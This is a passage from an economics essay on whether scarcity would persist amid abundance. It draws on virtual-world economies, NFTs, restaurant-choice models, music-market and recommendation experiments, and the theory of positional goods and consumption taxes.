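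But EverQuest also had quests to finish and monsters that players could beat only by teaming up, whereas visitors to the free worlds could do little except build, look around and chat. Companies' willingness to run a world also reflects its revenue, so a world that charges nothing will do badly by that measure however much its users enjoy it.

A year later Castronova (2002), in *On Virtual Economies*, offered a more careful account. Hardly anyone would buy a jigsaw with two pieces, and hardly anyone would buy one with nine hundred billion. Let F be a player's satisfaction, R the reward the game offers, C its difficulty and Ω the difficulty that suits the player best. Then

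F = αR − β(C − Ω)²

where α and β are positive weights. Suppose both weights are 1, R is 10 and Ω is 5. A game of difficulty 1 gives a satisfaction of −6, one of difficulty 4 gives 9 and one of difficulty 8 gives 1. Until difficulty reaches 5, this player would pay to have the game made harder.

The formula doesn't require anybody to go without. A printer can make a 500-piece jigsaw for everyone who wants one, and it is no easier to finish because the neighbours have it too. Difficulty is therefore compatible with abundance, but rank is not. Castronova's earlier explanation also depended on rank, since he thought prestige came from having the most powerful weapons in the world. If players mainly want difficulty, a company can give the sword to everyone who completes the quest, but if they want rank, the sword becomes less appealing as more people earn it.

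Prices in Norrath fit both explanations. Equipment never wore out, so the stock grew as players kept hunting. Castronova's index of 29 items fell by 29 per cent between the last quarter of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001, and items from the game's two recent expansions lost 59 per cent. New items fetched high prices only while few people had them, so the company had to keep inventing more. Some players complained that cheap equipment made the game too easy.

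If a government caps the rent of ten beach houses below the market-clearing price, some households go without. A game company that caps the price of a sword can avoid a shortage by making as many as players ask for. Castronova concluded that price controls, which most economists oppose, might be good policy in a game.

Later research gives his view some support. *Behavioral and Network Origins of Wealth Inequality* (2014) describes Pardus, a free browser game with no overall goal, in which everyone gets the same 5,000 action points a day. Many players still pursue honours or buy expensive items as status symbols. Designers count on such behaviour, and *Understanding Currencies in Video Games* (2022) lists artificial scarcity among their methods for selling virtual goods. *Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy* (2022) cites research suggesting that falling prices can bore players.

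Minecraft, one of the best-selling video games ever made, is evidence against him. Its creative mode gives players unlimited blocks of every type, as in Alpha World. The game also has a survival mode in which they must dig for materials, and its overall popularity doesn't show how many players would be content with creative mode. But it does at least show that plenty of people enjoy building when nothing is scarce.

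*Going Out of Business* (2016), a study of auctions in online games, adds a caution that applies to both sides. A virtual economy's behaviour depends largely on its design, so theories about real economies should be applied to it with care. For example, Pardus players pursue honours partly because the game's designers included them.

Norrath's players could also leave its shortages whenever they liked. More than half of Castronova's respondents worked full time, and players whose characters starved could still log off and eat. Their taste for scarce goods in a game therefore isn't evidence that they would accept a housing shortage. The survey also doesn't show whether people with no need to work would want such games more, because they lacked other challenges, or less, because they had no job to escape from. P2P Foundation's *Ludocapitalism and the Scarcity in Gaming Worlds*, an essay responding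 to Castronova, argues that the craving for scarcity kills the utopian spirit of older online worlds such as LambdaMOO.

### Numbered pictures

A non-fungible token, or NFT, is an entry in a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The entry records who holds a particular numbered item, usually a picture. Anyone can still copy the picture, so only the entry is scarce.

In spring 2021 the company Yuga Labs sold 10,000 tokens for cartoon apes at about $200 each. A year later the cheapest cost more than $400,000, and by the summer of 2023 the price had fallen by nearly nine-tenths. The supply stayed at 10,000, so changes in demand caused both the rise and the fall. A unique token can lose value too. A token for the first post on Twitter, by its co-founder Jack Dorsey, sold for $2.9 million in March 2021. When the buyer tried to resell it a year later for $48 million, the best bid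 by his deadline was about $280.

According to Tomlin's *32 NFT predictions that aged like milk* (2026), NFTs were a multi-billion-dollar market at their peak in 2022, but even the leading collections have since, with few exceptions, plummeted in value or been abandoned. In January 2022, OpenSea, then the largest marketplace, alone handled about $5 billion of sales. EconoTimes' *Weekly NFT Sales Reach $42.13 Million; Ethereum Ranks First* (2026) reports that sales across the whole market totalled $42.13 million in the last week of October 2026, with an average transaction of about $45. At that rate, the market would take more than two years to match OpenSea's sales for that one month.

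By mid-November, weekly NFT sales were $35.11 million, according to EconoTimes' *NFT Sales Rise to $35.11 Million as Transactions Decline* (2026), and Courtyard's collection sold the most. Its tokens represent physical trading cards that the company keeps in a vault, so its buyers want something that a computer cannot copy.

Issuers could limit the size of each collection but not the number of collections. Thousands of people launched their own, and buyers could soon choose among millions of numbered cartoons. Yuga Labs itself added up to 20,000 "mutant" apes within months of the first sale.

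Scarcity also depends on demand. An edition of ten is abundant if only three people would accept one as a gift. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that people care about originals partly because originality makes a thing scarce and hence a status symbol. NFTs were scarce, and the ledger gave them the kind of secure record of origin that Catalini and colleagues expect to become valuable. Ape NFTs conferred status while enough people admired their owners for having one, and they lost it when that admiration faded, even though the ledger remained accurate.

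Many buyers did not care about the pictures and hoped to resell them for more. Prices from 2021 and 2022 therefore don't show how much of the demand was speculation and how much was admiration. People in a post-scarcity economy would have less reason to speculate because most goods would already be free, but some might still do it to afford things that remain scarce, such as beach houses.

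## How shared tastes create excess demand for the best items

Any good in fixed supply becomes less scarce when fewer people want it, as the ape tokens did. People differ, so one might hope that a post-scarcity economy would have little left to ration. Some families would want a house on the bay and others one in the mountains, and each place might have room for everyone who preferred it.

Differing tastes reduce excess demand, but they remove it only if people's first choices happen to match the capacity of each place. Tastes usually overlap, and a moderate overlap is enough to leave dozens of people competing for a few places while others are half empty.

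### A hundred people and a hundred seats

Suppose 100 people can eat free at any of ten restaurants, each with ten seats. There is a seat for everyone, but some people may not get into the restaurant they like best.

If tastes are purely personal, each person is equally likely to prefer any of the ten, whatever the others prefer. The number X who prefer a given restaurant then follows a binomial distribution:

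P(X = k) = C(100, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(100 − k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 100. The average is ten, but exactly ten people prefer a given restaurant only 13 per cent of the time. If 13 do, three miss out, and if seven do, three seats stay empty. The expected number who miss out at one restaurant is the sum of (k − 10) × P(X = k) over every k above ten. That sum works out at 9 × P(X = 10), or about 1.19, so across all ten restaurants about 12 people miss their first choice through chance alone.

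When people choose at random, more of them miss out if each venue has fewer places. Chakrabarti, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2007), in *The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization*, modelled the cheap restaurants where Kolkata's day labourers ate lunch. The labourers went on foot and had no time to try a second restaurant. The model has as many restaurants as customers, with one seat in each and the same price everywhere. If customers choose at random, about 37 per cent of the restaurants get nobody, so about 63 per cent of the customers eat. Vermeers and beach houses are more like these one-seat restaurants than like a dining room for ten.

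The customers in this model agree on which restaurants are better, and fewer of them eat when they act on that agreement. If each restaurant attracts people in proportion to its place in the shared ranking, the share who eat falls to about 58 per cent, according to *Econophysics* (2009). When Chakrabarti and colleagues also let everyone who had eaten on one day try the top restaurant on the next, the share settled at about 43 per cent.

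If tastes are identical, all 100 people in the first example want the same restaurant. Ten get in, and the other 90 miss out while 90 seats elsewhere stay empty.

### When tastes partly overlap

Economists often use the logit choice rule for the cases in between. It treats a person's liking for a restaurant as the sum of a common part, which is the same for everybody, and a personal part that varies at random. Suppose the nine ordinary restaurants have equal common appeal and the favourite has d more. If the personal parts follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the share of people who like the favourite best is

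e^d / (e^d + 9)

d is measured relative to how widely personal tastes vary, so it rises if the favourite improves or if people become more alike. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for simulated shoppers, with a separate parameter for randomness. When that parameter is close to zero, shoppers nearly always pick the item with the highest appeal, and when it is very large, they choose almost evenly among all the items.

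| Common appeal d | People who like the favourite best | Miss their first choice, ten seats each | Miss their first choice, twenty seats each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| ln 3 (1.1) | 25 | 19 | 5 |
| ln 9 (2.2) | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| ln 27 (3.3) | 75 | 65 | 55 |
| ln 81 (4.4) | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Identical tastes | 100 | 90 | 80 |

*Average numbers out of 100 people choosing among ten restaurants, including chance bunching.*

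When d is the natural logarithm of 9, half of the 100 people prefer somewhere other than the favourite, but the other 50 all want its ten seats. Whether a queue or a lottery allocates those seats, 40 people miss out, and about 40 seats elsewhere stay empty.

Suppose 100 people choose among ten restaurants with ten seats each, and 50 of them prefer the same one. Doubling every restaurant gives 200 seats but still leaves 30 people without their first choice. If all the restaurants grew at the same rate, each would need 50 seats, or 500 in total, for the favourite to seat everyone who wanted it. Adding 40 seats to the favourite alone would also be enough, but if it is a positional good, the extra seats would make it less desirable.

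### Why people want the same places

Some places are better by standards that nearly everyone shares, such as clean water at a beach or good cooking in a restaurant. Machines could narrow many of these gaps. If robots in all ten kitchens cooked equally well, d would fall. Gaps that come from a place's location or the history of an original would remain.

People may also want to be where others want to be. In *A Note on Restaurant Pricing and Other Examples of Social Influences*, the economist Gary Becker (1991) used this idea to explain why many successful restaurants, plays and sporting events don't raise their prices even though more people want to come than can get in. He assumed that a typical customer wants a thing more when other customers want it too, either to avoid being out of step or because popularity suggests quality. A restaurant that raised its prices or added tables until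 the queue vanished might therefore lose the crowd that made people want to come. Becker also used the assumption to explain why fashions change quickly, and why it is much easier for a place to go from "in" to "out" than the reverse.

The 100-person example can include this wish. Suppose the ten restaurants are equally good, but the common appeal of one of them rises by ln 9 for every 40 people above ten that everyone expects to want it. If everyone expects ten people to want it, its extra appeal is zero and ten people do. If everyone expects 90, its extra appeal is 2 ln 9, or ln 81, and 90 people do. Fifty is a tipping point. The restaurant attracts 63 people if everyone expects 60, but only 37 if everyone expects 40. A restaurant no better than its neighbours can therefore attract 80 more people than it can seat.

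*Solidarity in Consumption* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 2000) uses the term "solidarity goods" for things that gain value as more people enjoy them. People like to enjoy some of these together, such as films in a cinema, and others alone, knowing that others are watching too. Goods enjoyed alone need not run short, because a broadcast of a final can reach any number of homes. The wish for company causes excess demand only when people want to be in the same room or stadium. The paper uses "exclusivity goods" for things that lose value as more people enjoy them, which include status goods.

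A restaurant queue is weak evidence for Becker's explanation. Kapoor (2020), in *Inefficient incentives and nonprice allocations*, doubts that the explanation applies much beyond fashionable luxuries, and tested whether slow table turnover was causing queues at a chain restaurant in the suburbs of Toronto. On busy nights, a hundred or more customers could leave after hearing how long they would have to wait. When Kapoor paid the waiters a bonus for serving more people on Fridays and Saturdays, queues shortened substantially and short-run profit rose by at least 49 per cent, so slow turnover had caused much of the waiting. Kapoor found no sign that customers later came back less often, as they might have if the crowd had attracted them.

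### Imitation in a free music market

People also copy others because a popular choice is probably a decent one, and copying saves the trouble of comparing everything. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) measured how far copying concentrates demand. The study's website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most recruited from a site popular with American teenagers. Participants could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and download it free.

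The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. They randomly put a fifth of the participants in an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest joined one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count began at zero. The researchers used the independent group's choices to measure each song's quality, since that group could not copy anyone. In the first experiment, which began in October 2004, each person saw the songs in a random order on a grid. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

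Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs are downloaded equally and approaches 1 as one song takes nearly all the downloads. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and the ranked list increased the inequality. Success also became harder to predict, as the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

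The ranked list made popularity more visible and also put popular songs where people look first, so part of the extra inequality in the second experiment may come from convenience. The comparison between the eight worlds and the independent group in the first experiment avoids this problem, since the order was random for everyone. Participants lost almost nothing by choosing badly, and half of them listened to at most one song. Salganik and colleagues suspect that influence is far stronger outside the laboratory, where advertising and critics add to it.

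Nobody missed out on a song, because the site could copy the files without limit. If the songs had been concerts with a fixed number of seats, the same behaviour would have caused excess demand, and which concert sold out would have depended partly on what the first few people happened to choose. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, showed people an inverted ranking of the songs' true popularity. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

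### Whether recommendations narrow or spread demand

Software that suggests what to watch, buy or visit might reveal people's differing tastes, or it might push everyone towards the same hits. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, which supports the first, more hopeful possibility. It studied 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. Some kept the old recommendation system, while others received each improvement as the company released it. Subscribers pay nothing extra per film, so they choose much as they would if films were free.

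Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix during the project, describe taste as a title's general popularity plus each viewer's personal liking for it, much as the logit rule does. A recommendation system with little data about a title tends to fall back on popular ones, and a better system needs less data to find people who would like something else. Improving the system lowered the concentration of recommendations by 5.7 per cent and of viewing by 1.2 per cent on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all titles' shares. Viewing moved from the most popular 5 per cent of titles to moderately popular ones, while the least popular half gained hardly anything. People also watched slightly more, which suggests that the new recommendations suited them.

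The effect is small compared with the excess demand in the 100-person example. If 50 people want the favourite, a 1.2 per cent fall in the index cuts that number to about 49.6. Thirty such improvements, or five years' worth, would cut it to 39, which is still nearly four times the number of seats, and nobody has shown that the gains would continue at that pace. The experiment compared a good recommendation system with a slightly better one, so it does not show what viewers would choose without recommendations.

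In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), Barlacchi and colleagues simulated shoppers and music listeners from real purchase and listening records, and retrained recommendation systems on the choices they had influenced. Most systems led individual shoppers to explore more but made purchases as a whole less varied, by up to 28 per cent. For example, if ten friends each give up a different local café for the same three famous ones, each friend visits more cafés but the group visits fewer. At a single moment, heavier use of recommendations seemed to widen individual choice, but over time, with use held constant, individual variety fell under every system tested.

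Most of this research concerns songs, films and products, which any number of people can enjoy. Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, simulated recommendations for restaurants and other food venues with limited room. In each of four American metropolitan areas, 4,000 to 8,000 simulated residents followed the recorded daily schedules of real people. The researchers retrained the recommendation software every week for about three simulated years. Once a venue was full, the software stopped suggesting it for the rest of the week. Even so, at least a fifth of the venues ended up with no visits under every algorithm, and retraining caused more than half of this loss. The simulated residents were a small sample of each area's population, so a venue they abandoned would not necessarily close.

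Weng and colleagues then added a step that moved less popular venues up the list. This more than halved the number of abandoned venues under every algorithm, with a modest loss of accuracy. In a post-scarcity economy, software with data on free seats could steer people in the same way. This would shorten the queue at the favourite venue, but people who still preferred it would have settled for another.

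Tastes could become more alike if people let AI systems choose for them. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reviews early evidence that AI shopping agents vary less in their choices than people do and can concentrate demand on a few products. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that different AI models favoured very different products when offered the same eight in random positions. People using many different models might therefore still spread their demand across products, whereas people relying on a single model could behave more like the 100 people with identical tastes.

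### Whether abundance would let tastes spread out

The best reply to this pessimism is that abundance would change the choices on offer. If production is free, anyone can open a quiet restaurant for people who like sour soup. People with more leisure also have more time to discover what they like, and better recommendations can help them find it.

Under the logit rule, with n ordinary restaurants instead of nine, the favourite's share is e^d / (e^d + n). If d is ln 9, 81 ordinary restaurants are enough to reduce the number of people who like the favourite best to ten. Chance variation then leaves only about one person, on average, without a place there. Opening 72 new restaurants therefore does far more than doubling the ten existing ones. If d is ln 81, the same reduction takes 729 ordinary restaurants.

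This result depends on each new restaurant giving people another chance to find one they like better than the favourite. A second branch of an ordinary pizzeria mostly takes customers from the first and hardly reduces the crowd elsewhere. New niches are also easier to create for songs than for homes, because machines can supply endless new music, but someone who wants to live by the sea near their parents has few alternatives.

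Abundance could also make people's choices overlap more. People now often eat near home or work, at times that suit their shifts and at prices they can afford. These limits differ from person to person, which spreads demand. Free transport and more leisure would weaken these limits, and many people who now choose the local restaurant might try to get into the famous one.

Sales figures cannot show which effect is stronger, because a ten-seat restaurant serves ten people whether 11 or 90 wanted to come. Researchers would need to record people's first choices when everything is free, including requests the restaurant refused. The hopeful reply is right if, as goods become cheaper, the favourite's share of first choices falls towards its share of the seats, which is 10 per cent in the example. Researchers could investigate why the share changes by hiding other people's choices from a random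 group, as Salganik and colleagues did, and comparing it with a group that sees them.

Researchers would also need to know how much worse people consider their second choice. The Kolkata model assumes that even the worst lunch is worth more than half as much as the best, so a customer would rather be certain of the worst than compete with one other person for an even chance of the best. Customers who miss the favourite restaurant lose little if the one next door is almost as good. They lose more if only the favourite serves what they want. People who want something because others cannot have it will not be satisfied with a niche alternative that nobody envies.

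## Wanting what others lack, and the races it starts

Two families may bid the same amount for one of the ten beach houses, one because it wants to swim before breakfast and the other because few people have such a house. Ten more houses around the next bay would not harm the first family but would leave the second a little worse off.

The second family wants rank, a desire that can make people spend more and more without getting ahead, even when there is plenty for everybody.

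### Why both spend more

Economists often model this desire by splitting a person's satisfaction U into two terms, one for their own consumption and one for how it compares with the average:

U = m(x) + r(x − x̄)

Here x is what the person spends on something that others notice. m(x) is what they get from it and from the rest of their money, regardless of what anyone else has. x̄ is average spending, including their own, and r is the weight they put on being ahead.

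Frank (2004), in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, used job interview suits as an example. Looking good at an interview means looking better than the other candidates, so even people who aren't vain have reason to care. Suppose Anna and Ben want the same job, and each can buy a suit for £100 or £500. Let spending x be in hundreds of pounds and r be 2. Apart from rank, both are better off with the cheap suit because they have better uses for the other £400, so let m be 4 for the cheap suit and 2 for the expensive one. If only Anna buys the expensive suit, average spending is £300, so she gets 2 + 2 × (5 − 3) = 6 and Ben gets 4 + 2 × (1 − 3) = 0.

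| | Ben spends £100 | Ben spends £500 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna spends £100 | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Anna spends £500 | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

*Anna's payoff comes first in each cell, then Ben's.*

Anna and Ben each get more by buying the expensive suit, whatever the other does, so both spend £500. Neither looks better than the other, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 they would have got if neither had bought one.

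If Ben switches to the expensive suit while Anna keeps her cheap one, her payoff falls from 4 to 0. This is a positional externality, the loss that one person's purchase causes others by lowering their relative position. In a group of n people, each extra £100 that one of them spends raises the average by £100/n and lowers the others' combined payoff by r(n − 1)/n. The spender gains the same amount from higher rank. So if everyone cares equally about rank, these gains and losses cancel, and the extra spending gives the group only finer suits.

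Frank thinks such races also draw in people who never compare themselves with the rich. When top earners build bigger mansions, those just below them start to feel that their own houses are too small and build bigger ones, and so on down the income scale. He calls this an expenditure cascade. Even a family that doesn't care how big its house is may have to spend more on housing, because in the United States good schools tend to be in expensive neighbourhoods.

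Frank and two colleagues looked for cascades in 181 American school districts in 2000. They measured inequality by dividing the earnings of a family at the 95th percentile by those of the median family. Each extra point on this ratio went with a median house price about $38,000 higher, after they allowed for median income, the share of retired people and school spending. The average price was just under $125,000. In Danville, Indiana, for instance, the median family earned $10,000 less than in Mount Vernon, Illinois, but the median house cost more than twice as much. Danville's ratio was 4.6 and Mount Vernon's was 2.0.

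But Danville is a short drive from Indianapolis, while Mount Vernon is far from any big city. Well-paid commuters can push up Danville's prices by outbidding others for land, even if nobody there cares about keeping up with them. We therefore cannot use house prices to distinguish a race for rank from competition for a good location.

### What people say they would choose

Researchers try to separate the desire for more from the desire for more than others have by asking people to choose between imaginary worlds. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published the best-known survey of this kind, which they had given to 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. In one world the respondent earned $50,000 a year and other people earned $25,000. In the other the respondent earned $100,000 and other people earned $200,000, with prices the same in both. About half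 chose the first world, accepting half the income in order to earn more than others.

Solnick and Hemenway asked similar questions about other things, and called an answer positional if the person chose to have less in order to have more than others. This is close to Frank's sense of the word, not Hirsch's. In *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption*, respondents cared most about relative standing in their own attractiveness and in praise from a supervisor, and least in vacation time. *Mea Culpa*, an Overcoming Bias blog post that collects such results, also lists intelligence among the most positional. In a second survey by Solnick and Hemenway, published in 2005, health and safety came near the bottom. Respondents gave more positional answers about good things, such as restaurant meals, than about bad ones, such as painful dental work.

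Later surveys have found similar concerns, though the differences between goods were less clear. Respondents in *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption* cared about relative standing even in vacations and insurance, and about absolute amounts even in cars and housing. The University of Vermont, where Solnick teaches, summed up another of her surveys by saying that Americans want to be "just ahead of the Joneses", which suggests that a small lead is enough for many people.

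Critics doubt that such answers show how people behave. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* draws on new survey results and evidence on actual choices, and concludes that people pursue real income, not relative income. Choosing an imaginary salary has no consequences, so people may answer carelessly or say what they think sounds clever.

The income question also has a flaw. A respondent who earns $100,000 while everyone else earns $200,000 will probably never live on the bay, because others can outbid them for any house there. Solnick and Hemenway told people to assume equal prices, but respondents may find that hard to imagine for houses. The family that only wants to swim could therefore sensibly choose a lower income that is still higher than everyone else's. The question about praise is less open to this doubt, because praising one person doesn't leave less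 praise for others.

### Paying more because others are shut out

Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, used real purchases. They suppose that a thing becomes more attractive to its owner if somebody else wants it even more and cannot have it. The most a buyer will pay is then

v + α × max(w − v, 0)

where v is how much the buyer likes the thing for itself, w is how much the keenest excluded person would like it, and α is the strength of the motive. Suppose α is 0.9, roughly what Imas and Madarász estimated from their first experiment, though they warn against relying on the figure. A buyer who likes a print enough to pay $4 for it will pay $8.50 if somebody who would have paid $9 cannot get one. If the excluded person would have paid only $3, the buyer still pays $4.

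In the first experiment, 118 people from a university's volunteer pool each had $15 and could buy a T-shirt designed for the study. They wrote down the most they would pay. The experimenter then drew a price at random, and everyone who had offered more bought a shirt at that price. The offers did not affect the price, so nobody gained by offering less than the shirt was worth to them. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one person out of four, two out of six or three out of eight from buying. The median offer from those still allowed to buy was $5, compared with $2.50 in sessions where everyone could buy. The average offer was nearly 50 per cent higher.

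The second experiment had 274 participants and auctioned a single shirt in each session. When the experimenter barred two people at random from a group of six, the other four bid nearly 60 per cent more on average than a full group of six, although fewer rivals normally mean lower bids. Bids changed little overall when the experimenter barred the people who had said they wanted the shirt least. The theory predicts this, because their disappointment adds nothing to the winner's pleasure.

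Imas and Madarász ran their third experiment online, where nobody could see who had missed out. Each of 446 people made offers for an art print, knowing that one, two or three strangers could be barred from buying it by computerised coin tosses. Participants who learned that the strangers wanted the print at least as much as they did offered 68 cents more when three strangers were at risk than when one was, on top of an average of $3.67. Those who learned that the strangers wanted it less did not raise their offers. This comparison is the best evidence that the unmet desire matters, and not just the smaller number of buyers. Even so, only 51 per cent of the first group offered more when more strangers were at risk, while 20 per cent offered less.

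In the last experiment, 100 people each made two offers for a print, one in case everybody could buy one and another in case 40 of them, chosen at random, could not. The median offer rose from $4 in the first case to $6 in the second. Imas writes in a later essay, *What will be scarce?*, that willingness to pay "roughly doubled" in this research. That fits the median in the first experiment, but not the average in that experiment or the results of the last one.

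These people were spending a few dollars on objects they had never seen before, so the percentages may not carry over to houses. Becker tried to explain the queues outside popular restaurants, and thought diners wanted a crowd inside. The results suggest that some diners may also like knowing that other people are waiting to get in.

The last experiment suggests that a company has less reason to exclude people when it can copy its product for nothing. Barring 40 of the 100 people would have raised the seller's profit only if each print cost at least $2 to supply. When copies are nearly free, a seller can charge a low price and profit from almost every customer, so turning away 40 per cent of them loses a lot of profit. In Imas and Madarász's theory, excluding a smaller share still raises profit.

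Imas and Graelin Mandel then asked whether exclusivity adds as much value to work made with AI. According to Imas, people bid for physical art prints whose descriptions mentioned different degrees of AI involvement. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, added 44 per cent to the value of human-made work but only 21 per cent to that of AI-generated work. Imas attributes the difference to people seeing anything made with AI as reproducible, however many copies exist.

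The AI prints probably started from a lower value too. Experiments reviewed in *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people like the same picture less after reading that a machine made it, even when they say they cannot tell such pictures from human work. But Abel and Johnson (2025) point out in *Would you read a story written by a machine?* that stated preferences for human work may not translate into what people pay. In their experiment, readers who believed that a story was AI-written rated it lower but gave up as much money and time to finish it as other readers did. That result does not conflict with a smaller exclusivity premium for AI prints, because a story can reach any number of readers.

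The 44 per cent premium would also disappear once anyone could copy the human artist's print, unless buyers cared which print was made first and could check.

### Whether abundance ends the race

If the £500 suit cost nothing, Anna and Ben would both take it and still have their £400. Neither would look better than the other, but they would have wasted nothing, so the race over suits would end. Thorstein Veblen, the American economist who coined "conspicuous consumption", would have expected it to start again over other goods.

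In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), Veblen granted that an industrious society could eventually satisfy a demand for food and comfort, but he thought people accumulated wealth mainly because others judged them by it. People who fall below their community's usual standard lose others' respect and then their own. Those who reach it soon get used to it and want to be further ahead, and meanwhile the standard has risen. A general rise in wealth therefore could not satisfy people, however equally they shared it, because each wanted to have more than everyone else. Imas likewise calls comparative desire hard to satiate, though he adds that limited time may set a ceiling.

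Robert Nozick agreed about comparison but drew a more hopeful conclusion. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a man in an isolated mountain village who sinks 15 basketball shots out of 150, while his neighbours sink one. The man thinks he is good at it until a professional arrives. Nozick held that we can judge how well we do something only by comparing ourselves with others, so raising everybody's ability would not change their self-esteem. But people can compare themselves on many scales. Nozick thought a society could most easily avoid widespread differences in self-esteem if it had no common view of which scales matter most. Each person would then have a better chance of finding something they do fairly well that some other people value.

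The formula for rank shows where Nozick's argument differs from Veblen's. Gains and losses in rank cancel out only if people weight the scales the same way. Suppose Anna is one point above average at chess and one below at cooking, and Ben is the reverse. If both care equally about chess and cooking, each scores zero overall. If Anna cares only about chess and Ben only about cooking, both score one, and neither has taken anything from the other.

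Having more scales also puts more people near the top of at least one. If there are ten scales and a person's place on each is independent of their place on the others, the chance of being in the top tenth on at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent on a single scale. The real figure would be lower, since people who do well at one thing often do well at others.

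Anna also has to find people who admire chess players, because she can decide that cooking doesn't matter but cannot make her neighbours agree. According to the surveys, though, most people value attractiveness, intelligence and a boss's approval, which are also among the things that free production is least able to equalise. Nozick thought that people judge themselves by the important respects in which they differ from others, so if everyone had equally good clothes and furniture, looks and charm could matter more. Free cosmetic surgery might then just move the standard of beauty, as orthodontics has done. Frank points out that crooked teeth did not mark anyone's social position in Adam Smith's day, because even rich children had no access to cosmetic dentistry.

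Status from skill or service is still better than status from suits if the effort benefits others. Wikipedia's volunteers give one another "barnstars" for good work, and readers get better articles whether or not the editors wanted the barnstars. A pianist who practises six hours a day to outplay a rival also benefits her audience, although part of her effort only cancels the rival's. Entrance exams are worse in this respect. If two candidates compete for one place by memorising facts they will never use, the result is the same as in the table of suits, except that they lose hours instead of pounds.

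### Frank's tax, and what to do where little is sold

Frank compares positional externalities to pollution and would reduce them in the same way, by charging for them. If a tax reduced the satisfaction of anyone who bought the expensive suit by 4 units, the cheap one would become the better choice whatever the other candidate did. Taxing suits, houses and cars one by one would require officials to decide which purchases are for show. Frank therefore proposed higher income-tax rates on top earners in the 2004 lecture, and a progressive tax on consumption in *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (2008).

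Under such a tax, each household reports its income and savings, and pays tax on the difference above an allowance, at rates that rise with spending. At a top rate of 100 per cent, a £200,000 home extension costs a very rich household £400,000. *Purchase Disorder*, a review of Frank's work in Reason, explains that he would tax consumption so as not to discourage saving, and make the tax progressive because the rich spend more on display, whereas a flat rate would hit display and ordinary needs alike.

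Frank also had to explain why the state should interfere at all, since it tolerates many purchases that annoy other people. He would not ban purple shirts even if those who hate them would pay $2,000 to be rid of them and those who wear them would pay only $1,000 to continue. He thinks the freedom to choose one's clothes is worth more than any one shirt, and that the offended can get used to purple. A family that can afford only a district with worse schools cannot adjust so easily, and he thinks that harm justifies a tax.

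The main objection is that people would turn from private spending to things that may be just as positional. Frank accepts that it matters how positional the alternatives are. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), he argues that the waste arises because people care about relative consumption more in some areas than in others. Suppose Anna would otherwise have spent her £400 on a holiday, and cared as much about having a better holiday than Ben as about having a better suit. She would lose as much rank on the holiday as she gained with the suit, so she would have no reason to overspend on either. Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner (2023), in *Positional preferences and efficiency in a dynamic economy*, work out when concern for relative consumption and wealth causes no inefficiency, and what taxes should do when it does.

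The surveys support Frank on leisure, since vacation time was the least positional good in 1998. They support him less on public services, on which he wanted to spend some of the revenue. In 2005 Solnick and Hemenway found positional answers more common for public goods than for private ones. Saving may be positional too, since people can compare fortunes as well as houses. Econlib (2011) objected to Frank's own example, arguing that if school quality is inherently relative, halving every school's budget should leave no student worse off. Schools teach children to read as well as ranking them, so the cut would do harm. But a bigger house also gives a family more room, and the tax would discourage that too. The right tax rate depends on how much of each purchase is for rank, which nobody has measured well enough to set one.

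In a post-scarcity economy, a consumption tax would have little to fall on. Free goods such as suits would raise no revenue and would not need taxing. Things in fixed supply would still sell, but a tax on them would fall on their owners. Suppose tenants will pay £50,000 a year for each of ten beach houses and the government takes £20,000 of it. Tenants still pay £50,000, owners keep £30,000, and the same ten families live on the bay. The tax redistributes scarcity rent without changing anyone's rank among the tenants. It would slow the race only if people now work longer to outbid one another and the tax makes the extra work less rewarding.

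Contests that people win by putting in more hours need limits on those hours. In American college sport, the National Collegiate Athletic Association lets teams require no more than 20 hours of training a week in season, so that no coach has to demand 40 because a rival does. Many athletes train longer by choice, which shows that a limit is hard to enforce even when a coach sets the schedule. Such limits would be impossible to enforce in informal contests, such as trying to be more charming than other people.

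A government could also forbid companies to withhold free copies from anyone who asks. Under Imas and Madarász's formula, however, withholding a copy can increase total satisfaction even when the copy costs nothing. Suppose ten people own a print that each values at $4, and a company refuses a copy to an eleventh who values it at $9. With α at 0.9, the refusal adds $4.50 to each owner's pleasure, or $45 in all, and deprives the eleventh person of $9 worth. The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, thought such sums should leave out antisocial preferences such as envy and malice. If enjoying another person's disappointment is also antisocial, then on his view the eleventh person should get the print.

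## Where spending goes when other goods become cheap

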